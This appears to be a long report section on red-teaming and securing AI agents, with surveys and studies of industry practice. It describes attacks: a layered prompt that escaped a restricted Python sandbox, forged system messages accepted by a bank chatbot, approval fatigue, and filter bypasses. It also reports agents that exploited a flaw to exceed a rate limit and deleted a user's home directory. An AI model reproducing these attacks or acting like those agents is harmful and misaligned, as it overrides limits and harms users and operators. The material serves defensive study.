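Many of the red team's findings also have little to do with AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe one operation in which a video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made file that made the service access internal resources. The service's developers fixed this as they would have in any other software, by updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network.

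The chipmaker NVIDIA described a more integrated arrangement in 2024. In the conference talk *Practical LLM Security*, Harang (2024), a principal security architect at the company, presented its AI red team and product security staff as "one team" that had tested dozens of LLM systems. Harang argued that the problems were the same as before and only the attack surface was "(somewhat) new".

In one of Harang's cases, an application answered questions about data by having a model write short programs and then running them. It checked that each question was on topic, and it allowed only a limited form of Python. A researcher wrote a single prompt with a layer for each stage. The prompt got past the topic check, made the model write hostile code, and broke out of the restricted Python, which let the researcher run any command on the machine. The immediate remedy was to block the release, and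 the longer-term one was a short-lived sandbox with no outside network access.

Some of the remedies lay outside the AI system. Harang describes assistants that searched a whole company's files and turned up confidential documents because people had set the permissions wrongly. The remedy was to correct the permissions, which an AI red team doesn't usually control. In another case, a filter blocked any question about a secret project, so employees could discover the project's name by trying different names until one was blocked.

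A test of a bank's chatbot shows why a team needs both kinds of skill. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, tested the chatbot before launch, and *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes the result. The testers found an exposed connection that let them inject database commands and take control of the database server. The customer's browser also sent the conversation history back to the bank with each message, in a form that anyone could edit. The testers added fake system messages to the history, which the model accepted as genuine, and so made unauthorised changes to accounts.

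An ordinary web tester would probably have found the database flaw, but might not have known that a model would follow instructions in a forged history. Daniels and Muneer recommend attaching a cryptographic code to the history so the bank's software can detect changes. They also recommend dropping any system message from the user's side. Both measures are conventional application security, but a developer has to understand the model to see why they are needed.

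Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a mixed team, with specialists in policy, enforcement, data science and threat intelligence working alongside engineers.

None of these companies reports how its results changed after it reorganised, so the dispute rests on arguments and individual cases. On balance, the cases support integration, as do the six agencies, provided that someone on the team knows how to attack a model. The retailer would do better to train one or two people in application security and hire outside testers before a major launch than to set up an AI team too small to understand its payment systems.

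### Controls that every product must use

Even a large red team can't examine every product, so a company can also set requirements that apply whether or not a specialist reviews them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes an internal standard that the company has rebuilt around models, platform services and applications. Some core requirements always apply, and others depend on how a system is used. Some of the strictest measures apply to systems with the strongest cyber capabilities. Microsoft has also trained thousands of engineers and product managers in subjects such as defending against prompt injection.

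Safe Url is a similar technical control. OpenAI built one mechanism and uses it in several products, so an improvement reaches all of them at once. At the retailer, a central tool service could enforce the $50 refund limit for every agent, including one that a marketing employee built quickly.

A fault in a shared control also affects every product that relies on it, and one design rarely suits everyone. Anthropic ended up with three kinds of isolation because people chatting on its website, developers and office workers need different access and differ in how closely they can supervise an agent. It seems sensible to require an outcome, such as that no agent can send customer data to an unapproved recipient, and to let product teams propose alternatives to the shared control for achieving it.

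Microsoft doesn't say how many products have failed its requirements or how often it grants exceptions. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how strictly Microsoft enforces the standard when a team faces a deadline.

### From a review before release to a continuing cycle

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that could also operate a browser, had a more traditional review in 2025. VentureBeat reports that 16 security researchers had 40 hours to test it and found seven exploits that worked across the system. A wider network of testers submitted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Such a review covers one version at one point in time, whereas the attacks and retraining for Atlas continued after its release.

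Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft describe "break-fix cycles", in which a team attacks a system, fixes it and attacks it again, because a fix can create a new weakness. Microsoft ran several of these cycles on its Phi-3 models.

Specialists alone can't repeat every attack after every change, so Microsoft has moved some of the work to engineers. RAMPART, the testing tool it released in May 2026, lets them turn a red-team finding into a regression test. Microsoft expects engineers to write and run these tests and to treat a failure like any other bug. Its red team built the tool, and the company used it internally before releasing it, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*. A companion tool, Clarity, gives a team questions about its design before anyone writes code, when a mistake is still easy to correct.

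Teams still have to choose sensible pass marks. Microsoft gives the example of a test that passes if an action is safe in at least 80 per cent of runs. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about a 67 per cent chance of succeeding within five tries against a system that only just passed. That risk might be tolerable if success meant a clumsy reply, but not if it meant a refund to a stranger.

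Red teams also use what they learn to decide what to look for next. Microsoft (2025) listed the ways agents fail, based on its own red teaming and discussions across the company. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after Microsoft had spent another year testing deployed agents. Testers most consistently exploited weaknesses in human approval. They wore people down with requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. In several operations, an outside message led to stolen data or access to further systems without anyone clicking anything after starting the agent.

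Microsoft therefore recommends building the approval request from the tool call itself, since a compromised agent may describe its action misleadingly. An employee at the retailer would then see "$45 to an account first used today" even if the agent had described the payment as a routine correction.

Companies still have to decide how widely to release a product while they continue to find and fix attacks. A limited preview exposes fewer people to any weaknesses that testing missed. Anthropic first offered its Claude extension for the Chrome browser as a research preview, improved the model and its filters, and cited the better test results when it moved the extension to a wider beta. OpenAI, by contrast, was finding and fixing new attacks on the Atlas agent when users already had it.

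By autumn 2026, OpenAI was applying the same approach to its own corporate systems. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* describes a sprint in which more than 250 people, working with the urgency of an incident response, used the company's models to find and fix vulnerabilities. It names Cloudflare, Ramp and Google as companies exploring similar methods. In November, OpenAI announced another sprint with researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral.

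### What the companies leave out

Companies report failure rates inconsistently. Microsoft says its testers got around human approval "at very high frequency" but gives no number. Anthropic reports that 1.4 per cent of attacks on its browser extension succeeded with its best model at the time, and adds that even 1 per cent is a meaningful risk. Each company chooses its own attacks and counting method, so readers can't use these figures to rank products.

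The companies say even less about costs. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest runs of that type, but doesn't say how much the training cost. Bullwinkel and colleagues report the number of operations but not how many people worked on them or for how long. These details don't help a retailer decide whether to hire a tester or buy a filter.

Companies rarely describe security measures they have abandoned. Anthropic's account of moving part of Cowork out of its virtual machine is an exception. Microsoft says that a year of red teaming disproved some of its earlier predictions, but doesn't identify them in its announcement. OpenAI lists the defences that Atlas has, but doesn't mention any that it tried and dropped. Other companies may therefore be repeating experiments that have already failed.

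It is also hard to confirm that a fix worked. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* charts the urgent findings that staff marked as completed, but cautions that a completed mark doesn't show that anyone independently verified a deployed fix. Most companies' accounts would benefit from the same caveat. Daniels and Muneer don't say whether the bank repaired its chatbot, postponed the launch or went ahead.

Outside critics have complained about this secrecy for some time. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) found little agreement on what red teaming involves and argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Anthropic and OpenAI partly addressed these criticisms in their 2026 accounts, which describe particular attacks and the changes that followed. Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account of its sandboxes and noted that such products rarely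 come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

Companies that use AI without building models are almost absent from these accounts. The bank is anonymous, and its account comes from the consultants who broke into its chatbot. Andon Labs appears only as the target of OpenAI's test. A firm like the retailer has little to gain from publishing its weaknesses, and it may worry about attackers, customers and lawsuits. The companies that do publish tend to have large security teams and a commercial reason to discuss their work, so their security practices are probably well ahead of the average.

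## What surveys and interviews say about common practice

Most companies that run AI agents never describe their security work in public, so researchers have to ask them. One of the most detailed studies is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), led from the University of California, Berkeley. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams about agents they had built and collected 306 survey responses from practitioners. The main survey results come from the 86 responses about agents in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so some percentages are based on about 30 answers.

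| Finding | Method | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 68 per cent of agents take at most 10 steps before a person steps in | Survey | 60 |
| 74 per cent of agents depend on people to check their output | Survey | 31 |
| 69 per cent of agents retrieve confidential or sensitive data | Survey | About 29 |
| 75 per cent of teams have no benchmark set | Interviews | 20 |
| Old models stay in use because upgrades break agents | Interviews | One team cited |

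The researchers found respondents through Berkeley events, an online course and professional networks, and they advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. Even if the 31 people who answered the question about checking had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 86 per cent.

### Short tasks, human checks and old models

Forty-seven per cent of the surveyed agents take fewer than five steps before a person intervenes. Limits like these stop an agent from pursuing a mistaken plan for hours, but a theft can take just a few steps. In the refund fraud described earlier, the retailer's agents needed only a mailbox search, a request to the billing agent and one call to the refund tool.

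Human checking can also miss an attack, because the experts mostly judge whether an answer is correct. An employee who reads a draft reply about a late parcel can see whether the delivery date is right, but not that the assistant opened another customer's order while writing it. Some of the interviewed teams had a model score each answer and sent experts only the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest, so a high-confidence reply shaped by a hostile email could easily get through unread.

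Pan and colleagues define a benchmark set as a chosen collection of tasks with expected results. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had none and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of live use. A/B tests compare results from groups of users given different versions. They are reasonable for learning which version customers prefer but poor for finding security faults, because two versions may perform identically until somebody attacks one of them. A team without a benchmark set also has no fixed cases for regression testing.

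Part of the explanation is that testing can be slow and expensive. Some teams in regulated fields had to spend months collecting and labelling data before they had anything to test against. Clear results are also hard to get. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) is a study of people who build software-engineering agents, which write and repair code. It draws on interviews with 20 people from 12 organisations, held between February and May 2026. Eighteen of them described trouble finding a reliable way to tell whether an agent's work was good. One got different scores from running the same version twice and could not tell whether a failure was due to chance or a design fault. That person also said that rerunning the tests after every code change would cost too much.

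Teams also hesitate to change models. Developers write prompts and checks around how a particular model behaves, and a newer model can break them. Pan and colleagues describe a team that kept older models running alongside the updated ones for this reason. Some of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees saw their agent's behaviour change because the provider had updated the model, even though the team had changed nothing.

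Keeping an old model carries a security risk. A team that could not move off GPT-5.1, for example, would have stayed exposed to the fake-reasoning attack that OpenAI's newer models mostly resist. But without a benchmark set, a team that upgrades can't tell what else has changed.

### Correctness first, security through restrictions

The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed said they put quality and correctness before security and relied on the agent's design to keep it safe. Six teams made their agents read-only. One of these agents investigates outages, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which an engineer carries out. Three teams used a sandbox or a simulated environment. One of their agents updates old code in a mirrored copy of the system, and its changes go into the real system only after software has verified them.

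Another team built a layer of functions between its agent and the production tools, and let the agent call only those functions. One more team gave its agent the same permissions as its user, but found that the agent could bypass them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. At most 11 of the 20 teams used any of these methods.

The survey is weaker evidence that security comes second. When 29 respondents ranked five groups of challenges, 38 per cent put technical performance first and 17 per cent put compliance and user trust first. But defending against manipulation was in a different group, along with testing and connections to older software, so the rankings can't show how much respondents worried about attackers.

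The restrictions are a sensible way to control an agent's actions. A read-only agent can't pay a refund, even if the model follows instructions in a hostile email. The six agencies' guidance recommends similar limits. A team that has done little beyond restricting its agents has probably prevented more harm than one that bought a filter but let its agent keep issuing refunds.

The restrictions protect data much less well. Read-only agents still have access to data, and 69 per cent of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential or sensitive data. The retailer's retrieval assistant had no tool for sending messages, yet it could leak an address through a link that loaded automatically. One healthcare team in the study handled privacy through a contract that prohibits the model provider from training on the team's data, but this does not protect the data from attackers.

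Pan and colleagues also note that 52 per cent of the surveyed agents mainly serve a company's own employees, where errors tend to do less harm and help is nearby. This is less reassuring for the interviewed teams, 15 of which served users at other companies. Agents for employees may also read emails from strangers, which could contain attacks.

The teams imposed the restrictions largely because agents made mistakes. As agents make fewer mistakes, managers will want to remove the restrictions, but an agent that handles ordinary requests well may be no harder to attack. Suppose the retailer's agent drafts refunds for six months and employees correct only one in 200. The retailer could reasonably conclude that the agent can deal with honest customers by itself, but it would have learned very little about how the agent handles hostile emails, because few or none would have arrived.

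### What happens as the restrictions are lifted

Many companies already let agents do some work without approval. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 53 per cent of respondents said their agents did low-risk tasks autonomously while a person reviewed riskier actions. Another 13 per cent described fully autonomous agents. The survey drew online responses from 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and managing the accounts that software uses, commissioned the survey. Its sample differs too much from Pan and colleagues' for a comparison to show a trend.

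Monitoring was mostly periodic (59 per cent). A weekly review may be enough for an agent that drafts bug reports, since an engineer reads each one anyway. But if the retailer's refund agent started paying a thief on Monday, a team that reviewed its activity on Friday would discover the theft only after the money was gone.

Lyu and colleagues heard how capable agents with room to act can go wrong even when no attacker is involved. One agent in live use hit a limit on broadcasting messages. It kept trying for almost an hour, wrote a series of scripts and eventually got past the limit through a security flaw it had discovered. A cap of 10 steps would probably have stopped it. Another agent started several thousand sub-agents, which received more text than they could handle, lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory.

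Some of these builders knew the danger and accepted it because safeguards would slow the agent down. One interviewee said that "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed" and that people dealt with problems as they came up. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, so lack of expertise is unlikely to be the main reason.

When Lyu and colleagues surveyed 80 practitioners, 80.8 per cent rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt, for example through least privilege, sandboxes and human authorisation. That supports the official guidance, but practitioners who rate these measures as effective may not use them. The researchers recruited 55 of the 80 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and checked their experience by asking them to describe an agent they had built.

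### What red teamers and analysts are prepared for

A red team should be able to test whether an agent's restrictions hold, but much of the public material for red teaming concerns what a chatbot says. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Nineteen worked on single prompts with no conversation before or after. Ten reused existing collections and usually kept those collections' definitions of harm. Two of them complained that many of the prompts were near-copies of one another.

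Testing its refund agent with one of these collections might show the retailer whether the agent will explain how to build a bomb, but would not show whether a hidden line in an email can trigger a payment.

The study can't show how companies' own red teams work. Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited took part. The researchers also excluded work on security exploits when choosing whom to invite, so its absence among the interviewees is unsurprising.

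*Organization Matters* (2025) comes closer to company practice, drawing on interviews with 17 red teamers, content moderators and product managers. It describes organisational resistance and inertia as obstacles to effective red teaming, and suggests making red teaming part of the whole development process. Microsoft is attempting this by having engineers write and run red-team tests.

Analysts in security operations centres (SOCs) seem to know about prompt injection. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations about using LLMs in their own work. Participants kept bringing up prompt injection even though the researchers had left it off the list of risks they presented. Participants attributed the limits of LLMs in SOCs more to their SOCs' lack of readiness than to the models. They also worried that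 people who relied too heavily on a model would miss real attacks.

These interviews were about LLMs as tools for analysts, so they don't show whether any of the SOCs receive traces from their companies' customer-facing agents. The researchers also selected people who had used LLMs, and they probably know more about prompt injection than the average analyst.

### Agents missing from the inventory

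A security team can't restrict, test or monitor an agent that it doesn't know about, and many companies have no list of what they need to protect. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 29 per cent of businesses, and 70 per cent of large businesses, keep a list of critical assets.

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, 68 per cent of respondents reported high confidence in their view of the agents in their organisation, yet 82 per cent had discovered unknown agents in the past year, so at least half must have given both answers. Both answers can be honest, since a company that has just searched its systems thoroughly may find forgotten agents and feel more confident as a result. That explanation is less convincing for the 41 per cent of respondents who, according to SecurityBrief UK, had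 discovered unknown agents more than once.

The unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripts (51 per cent) and on LLM platforms (47 per cent), which include custom assistants and plug-ins. At the retailer, one might be a script that a warehouse manager wrote to summarise suppliers' emails and that runs under the manager's password. It reads text from strangers and can open everything the manager can. If the manager leaves, the script may keep running because nobody else knows it exists. Only 21 per cent of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents.

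Ownership is also unclear for agents that companies do know about. In a second survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 15 per cent of organisations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. When the retailer's SOC wants to stop an agent at night, it needs to know whom to call and what else will stop working.

Harness' *The AI Security Blind Spot* reports worse results. The research firm Sapio surveyed 500 people responsible for securing AI applications in the US, UK, France and Germany for Harness, which sells tools for building and securing software. Of these, 62 per cent said they had no way to tell where their organisation used LLMs. But when asked how they look for LLMs, 63 per cent said they monitor the access controls of AI agents. If everyone answered both questions, at least a quarter said they had no way to find LLMs and also named a way of looking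 for them.

The survey's wording may explain the 62 per cent. Other statements in it described unapproved AI as "a gaping chasm" in security and respondents as "flying blind". People who agree with such statements may be expressing a general worry rather than reporting a fact about their company, so the figure is probably a better measure of unease than of missing inventories.

The search methods are more useful. Besides checking access controls, 59 per cent monitored traffic between programs, 57 per cent asked developers and 47 per cent asked the finance department about spending on AI. The retailer's finance team could spot a monthly payment to a model provider even if nobody had told the security team about the agent behind it. But the finance team would miss free tools and any agent that a supplier had added to software the retailer already used. DSIT found that only 15 per cent of businesses,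 and 48 per cent of large ones, review the security risks of their immediate suppliers.

### Why incident rates range from 15 to 98 per cent

Estimates of how many organisations have had an AI security incident vary widely. The lowest of the broad figures comes from Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report*. Lakera sells protection for AI applications, and it found respondents through its own network, mailing lists and players of Gandalf, its game about tricking a chatbot. The highest, reported by AAP, comes from an Economist Enterprise study supported by Rubrik, which sells data backup and recovery.

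| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera, mid-2025 | 183 people working on AI or its security | A security incident involving generative AI in the past year | 15 per cent |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | An incident related to AI agents in the past year | 65 per cent |
| Harness | 500 people responsible for securing AI applications | A prompt injection incident at any time | 76 per cent |
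| Economist Enterprise with Rubrik, reported by AAP in 2026 | Over 800 decision-makers whose companies run live agents | A "disruptive agent-related incident" at any time | 98 per cent |

All four sponsors sell products that companies might buy after an incident. That could inflate the figures, but it can't explain the differences between them, because Lakera has the same interest and found the lowest rate.

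Part of the difference comes from who answered. Everyone in the Economist Enterprise study worked at a company with live agents. Only 45 per cent of Lakera's respondents were implementing generative AI, and 14 per cent had agents in production. If every incident in Lakera's survey happened at a company implementing generative AI, the incident rate among those companies would be about 33 per cent.

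The wording of the questions matters at least as much. A "disruptive agent-related incident" could be a crash with no attacker and no leak. Harness describes prompt injection as manipulating prompts "to insert malicious code or extract sensitive information", which might cover a failed attempt as well as a theft. It also lists as an incident any AI connected to company data without the security team's knowledge. A narrower question gives a lower figure. *SailPoint research highlights rapid AI agent adoption*, published by Digitalisation World, reports that 23 per cent of respondents to a survey by SailPoint, an identity-management company, said someone had tricked their agents into revealing access credentials.

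Harness's figures are also oddly similar across the six kinds of incident it asked about, from jailbreaking to runaway computing bills. Between 63 and 76 per cent of respondents reported each one, even though the problems have different causes and some are much easier to notice than others. Some respondents may have ticked everything that sounded familiar.

A company with more agents also has more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each agent independently has a 2 per cent chance of an incident in a year. A company with five agents would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one incident, and one with 100 agents about 87 per cent. Two surveys could therefore find very different rates even if every agent were equally safe. None of the four headline rates is adjusted for the number of agents.

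Careful companies may also report more incidents because they notice more. Lakera found that large enterprises described themselves as better prepared than others and reported more incidents. DSIT found a similar pattern for cyber attacks in general, with 69 per cent of large businesses and 42 per cent of the smallest reporting one in the past year. Larger companies are also bigger targets, so neither survey can show whether they report more because they detect more attacks or because they face more.

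The Cloud Security Alliance's respondents probably left out minor incidents, because they had forgotten them or did not think of them as incidents. IT Brief UK reports that none of the respondents who had an incident said it had caused no material business impact, and it seems unlikely that every incident involving an agent causes material harm. In DSIT's survey, the median business that had suffered a breach or attack put the cost of its most disruptive one at £0, though the comparison is rough because most of those were phishing attempts.

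A more useful survey would ask about one specific event over a fixed period. For example, it could ask whether, in the past 12 months, text from outside the company had caused an agent to send data or change a record without permission. It would also ask how many agents the company runs and how it discovered the event. The answers would help the retailer estimate its own risk, which none of the four figures in the table can do.

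### A government survey with a better sample

DSIT's survey has by far the best sample of those discussed here. The research company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 UK businesses for it between August and December 2025, chosen to represent firms of every size. The technical report for the previous year's edition, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), explains that many other cyber surveys are less representative because they leave out small firms, which make up the great majority of businesses, or collect answers only online.

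In DSIT's latest survey, 31 per cent of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24 per cent had security practices or processes for managing its risks. Results were much better in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, where 66 per cent reported clear guardrails defining what agents may do. Many of the businesses in DSIT's survey are tiny, and some of the 31 per cent had not started using AI, so they had little reason to prepare.

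Even this survey reveals little about agents. Its questions on AI cover use and precautions, and a firm whose staff use a chatbot to write letters counts the same as one whose agent issues refunds. The question about precautions is also so broad that a manager whose company has one written rule, against pasting customer data into a chatbot, could truthfully answer yes. DSIT warns that its breach figures include only breaches that businesses noticed and were willing to report. The same limit would apply to any question about prompt injection, since a fraudulent refund issued with a valid credential can look like ordinary business.

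## What public code and documentation show

Survey respondents can misjudge their own testing or misread the question. Many developers publish an agent's code, tests and settings, so researchers can also examine these directly. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) did this for 157 open-source agent projects.

They searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for phrases such as "AI agent" and "browser agent". They kept projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. Each project also had to connect to a model, include a runnable program, and give the model some way to act, such as running commands or editing files. Nearly half of the projects write or maintain software. Only 14 serve another specific field, as the retailer's refund agent would.

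The reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests, and had to point to a specific file for every safeguard or test they recorded. A safeguard was anything that authorises, limits, blocks or monitors the agent's actions, such as an approval prompt, a sandbox, or code that removes passwords from logs. Tests included ordinary software tests, benchmarks, and scripts that attack the agent. The reviewers recorded that these safeguards and tests existed but did not check how well they worked.

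### Many tests, few attacks

| Kind of test | Projects with it | Share of 157 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 137 | 87.3 per cent | OpenHands, a coding agent, checks that it cleans up old sandboxes |
| Security or safety | 95 | 60.5 per cent | Browser Use checks that its agent cannot open prohibited websites |
| Evaluation or red-team-like | 78 | 49.7 per cent | Google's Gemini CLI checks that its agent chooses the expected tools |
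| Prompt injection or similar attacks | 8 | 5.1 per cent | Hermes Agent tests attacks involving scheduled tools |

One project can appear in several rows. The third row includes ordinary benchmarks of how well an agent does its job, so it doesn't show that half of the projects do red teaming.

Even 5.1 per cent may be too high. One of the eight projects, oh-my-claudecode, checks that a fixed header comes first in the prompt for a helper agent and that the software rejects suspicious file paths. Both checks are sensible, but they would still pass if the model followed a hostile instruction inside a file with a normal name.

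In 45 of the 157 projects, the reviewers saw a way for outside text, such as a web page, to influence a later command or a disclosure of data. Dai and colleagues report that 97.8 per cent of these 45 projects, apparently all but one, had no prompt-injection test. That count looks low, since 156 of the 157 projects can contact outside services and most can operate a browser.

The true share of projects that test for prompt injection could be somewhat higher than the study's figure. If the reviewers had missed five projects, the share would be 8.3 per cent. Some developers also keep their tests private, with good reason if the tests contain working attacks. OpenAI publishes the code of its coding agent, Codex, but keeps GPT-Red in-house, so GPT-Red's attacks don't appear in the public code. Small volunteer projects are less likely to have private tests, because they rarely have a private red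 team.

### What the existing tests check

An earlier paper, *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), looked at individual tests instead of whole projects. It covered 39 frameworks (toolkits for building agents) and 439 applications built with them. The researchers read a sample of 759 test functions, each a single automated check, and identified which part of the agent each one tested.

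Around 1 per cent of the tests checked a prompt, and about 5 per cent checked the model. Tools and similar supporting code accounted for 30 per cent of the tests in frameworks and 39 per cent in applications. A developer could therefore delete a security rule from an agent's instructions, as in Anthropic's insurer example, and every test might still pass. Hasan and colleagues urge developers to add regression tests for their prompts.

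Part of the imbalance is natural, because an agent may have 30 tools and one set of standing instructions, so it needs more tests for its tools than for its instructions. The researchers also assigned each test only one subject, so they may have filed a test of the whole agent under its workflow or its output even if it would have caught a bad prompt. Ten applications contained about 70 per cent of the application tests, and the researchers sampled in proportion to the number of tests, so their figures for applications mostly describe those ten.

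Hasan and colleagues suggest that developers prefer to test parts whose results they can control. Cost may also discourage them, because a second model often has to judge the agent's replies. The paper cites a price of nearly $79 per 1,000 judgements with a leading reasoning model. At that price, judging 590 runs of the retailer's hostile-email test would cost about $47, plus the cost of running the agent. A company could easily afford that before a release, but a volunteer might not want to pay it after every change.

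The study covers only applications that already had tests. After removing copies and inactive projects, the researchers had 1,144 applications, of which only 439 had at least two test files with the usual Python file names. Some of the others may have used different names. Still, 87.3 per cent probably overestimates the share of agent projects that have tests, because Dai and colleagues looked only at fairly popular ones.

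Test suites can also leave much of an agent's code unchecked. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten very popular agents, all of which had working test suites. On average, the tests ran less than half of the code that handles a model's output, for example by turning a tool call into an action.

The researchers then planted small faults in this code and counted how many made a test fail. At the retailer, such a fault might change the refund limit from $50 to $500. The existing tests caught 33.6 per cent of the faults on average, ranging from 3.6 per cent for RD-Agent to 70.9 per cent for Kimi Code. The number of tests was a poor predictor of how many faults they caught. Aider and PR-Agent are similar in size and have almost the same number of tests (489 and 478), but Aider's tests caught 35 per cent of the faults and PR-Agent's caught 17 per cent.

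Developers tested security rules more thoroughly than most other code. Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 points where the software makes a decision that depends on the model's output. Thirty of these applied a policy, and developers had tested every outcome for 15 of them, compared with 14 of the 98 that coordinated the agent's work. To test its refund limit fully, the retailer would have to check both that a $40 refund goes through and that a $60 refund does not.

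The gaps matter in practice. A tool that Xiong and colleagues built to write tests for this kind of code found 122 faults in the agents, and the developers had confirmed 69 of them by the time of writing. But most tests of this kind use invented model replies, so they, like replayed tests, can't show how a real model would respond to a hostile email.

### One action, several routes

Dai and colleagues also found that a safeguard may cover one route to an action and miss another. Suppose a developer at the retailer asks a coding agent to free up space on a server, and the agent proposes a command to delete a folder of old order records. In an interactive session, the software shows the command and waits for approval. The developer notices that the folder also contains this month's orders and rejects the command.

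The same agent runs every night to fix failing tests. Nobody is there to approve its actions, so the developers run it in an automatic mode that doesn't ask first. If the approval check is built only into the interactive window, the agent can run the same delete command at night without any check.

Then someone installs a plugin that connects the agent through MCP to a file-management tool with its own delete function. The approval rule checks commands typed into the server's command line, so a request to this tool doesn't trigger it. The agent can now delete the folder during the day as well, without the approval prompt the developer is watching for.

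Dai and colleagues recorded the first situation, in which another mode may skip a check made in interactive use, in 123 of the 157 projects, and the second, in which a plugin or similar extension adds new capabilities, in 137. Over 90 per cent of the projects in each group had approval controls. But a project counted as having them even if they covered only one route.

The researchers described these situations as candidates for review and did not confirm that attackers could exploit them. For example, they noted that Codex has several ways to run commands and asked whether the same limits apply to each, but did not report any missing limits. Their concerns about a project called HexStrike AI were more specific. They recorded a way for a program to run commands on the host computer without logging in, and they found no sandbox.

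The exact counts are also uncertain. The reviewers used software and a language model to help search the code, then checked the results. They settled disagreements by discussion but did not measure how often they agreed. Different parts of the analysis give the number of projects with plugin concerns as 127, 144 and 137. It seems safe to say that most of the projects need this kind of review, but not that 87 per cent have a security hole.

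At least one released product has had this problem. Claude Code could run a project's commands before asking whether the user trusted the folder.

Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each safeguard to the action or the data it protects. The retailer could run the agent and its plugins under an account that has no permission to delete order records. The deletion would then fail in the interactive session, at night and through the plugin.

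The researchers also want every risky route to have a test that fails if someone removes its safeguard. The retailer would need to test the deletion all three ways, and again whenever it adds a plugin or a new mode. The safeguards can differ between routes. A sandbox, for example, still works at night, when nobody is there to approve actions. The reviewers found no sandbox in 39 of the 123 projects where a change of mode might bypass a check.

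### Fixes that leave another way in

Published vulnerabilities are firmer evidence, because someone has found and reported each one. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, presented at a software-engineering conference in 2025) collects 221 of them from 50 popular agent applications.

PALChain, a component of the agent toolkit LangChain, solved logic and arithmetic problems by having a model write a short Python program and then running it. An attacker could get it to run harmful commands on the computer, so LangChain's developers blocked several functions that can run such commands. Researchers got around the block with a function the developers had missed. The developers blocked that one too, and researchers then reached the dangerous commands through Python's internal structures. The developers eventually conceded that this kind of filter could not guarantee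 safety and moved PALChain to a separate package for experimental code.

Developers addressed 60 per cent of the vulnerabilities within 60 days, and half of all fixes took 11 days or less. But Shen and colleagues judged only 116 of the 159 attempted fixes to be effective, and 12 of those depend on users setting up the software correctly. Another 62 vulnerabilities had no fix, though developers disputed some of these reports.

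Of the 43 fixes that failed, 24 relied on incomplete filters, as PALChain's did. Another 17 consisted only of a warning or a move to an experimental package. Developers used isolation in only two cases, perhaps because a few extra checks are much easier to add to a program than a sandbox. A sandbox also doesn't help if an agent's job is to change a live database.

Some developers thought that people building on their toolkits should deal with the risk. A developer of LlamaIndex, another toolkit, wrote "There will ALWAYS be exploits" about tools that turn ordinary questions into database commands, and said that builders had to use them safely. That position is defensible for a toolkit with many possible uses, but if the retailer installs such a tool for its support agent, it becomes responsible for securing the tool and may not realize it.

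Only 37 per cent of the vulnerabilities involved parts that ordinary applications lack, such as the model or its prompts. The rest were mostly familiar software faults, which supports the six agencies' advice to keep AI security within ordinary security work. The dataset can't show how common vulnerabilities are, since more people look for them in popular projects.

### What commercial developers disclose

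A company's own agent may be better or worse protected than these projects. The retailer's refund limit would be in its payment system and its access rules in its identity system, so neither would appear in an agent's public code. A company may also install an open-source agent and turn off half its features. Companies that buy an agent often can't inspect its code, so they depend on the developer's documentation.

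*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what developers had published by the end of 2025 about 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and business products such as Salesforce's Agentforce. Twenty-three of the 30 were entirely closed-source. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries.

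| Public information | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, sometimes for a reward | 18 |
| A sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Results from tests of the agent's abilities | 9 |
| Results from the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card, or detailed test report, for the agent itself | 4 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

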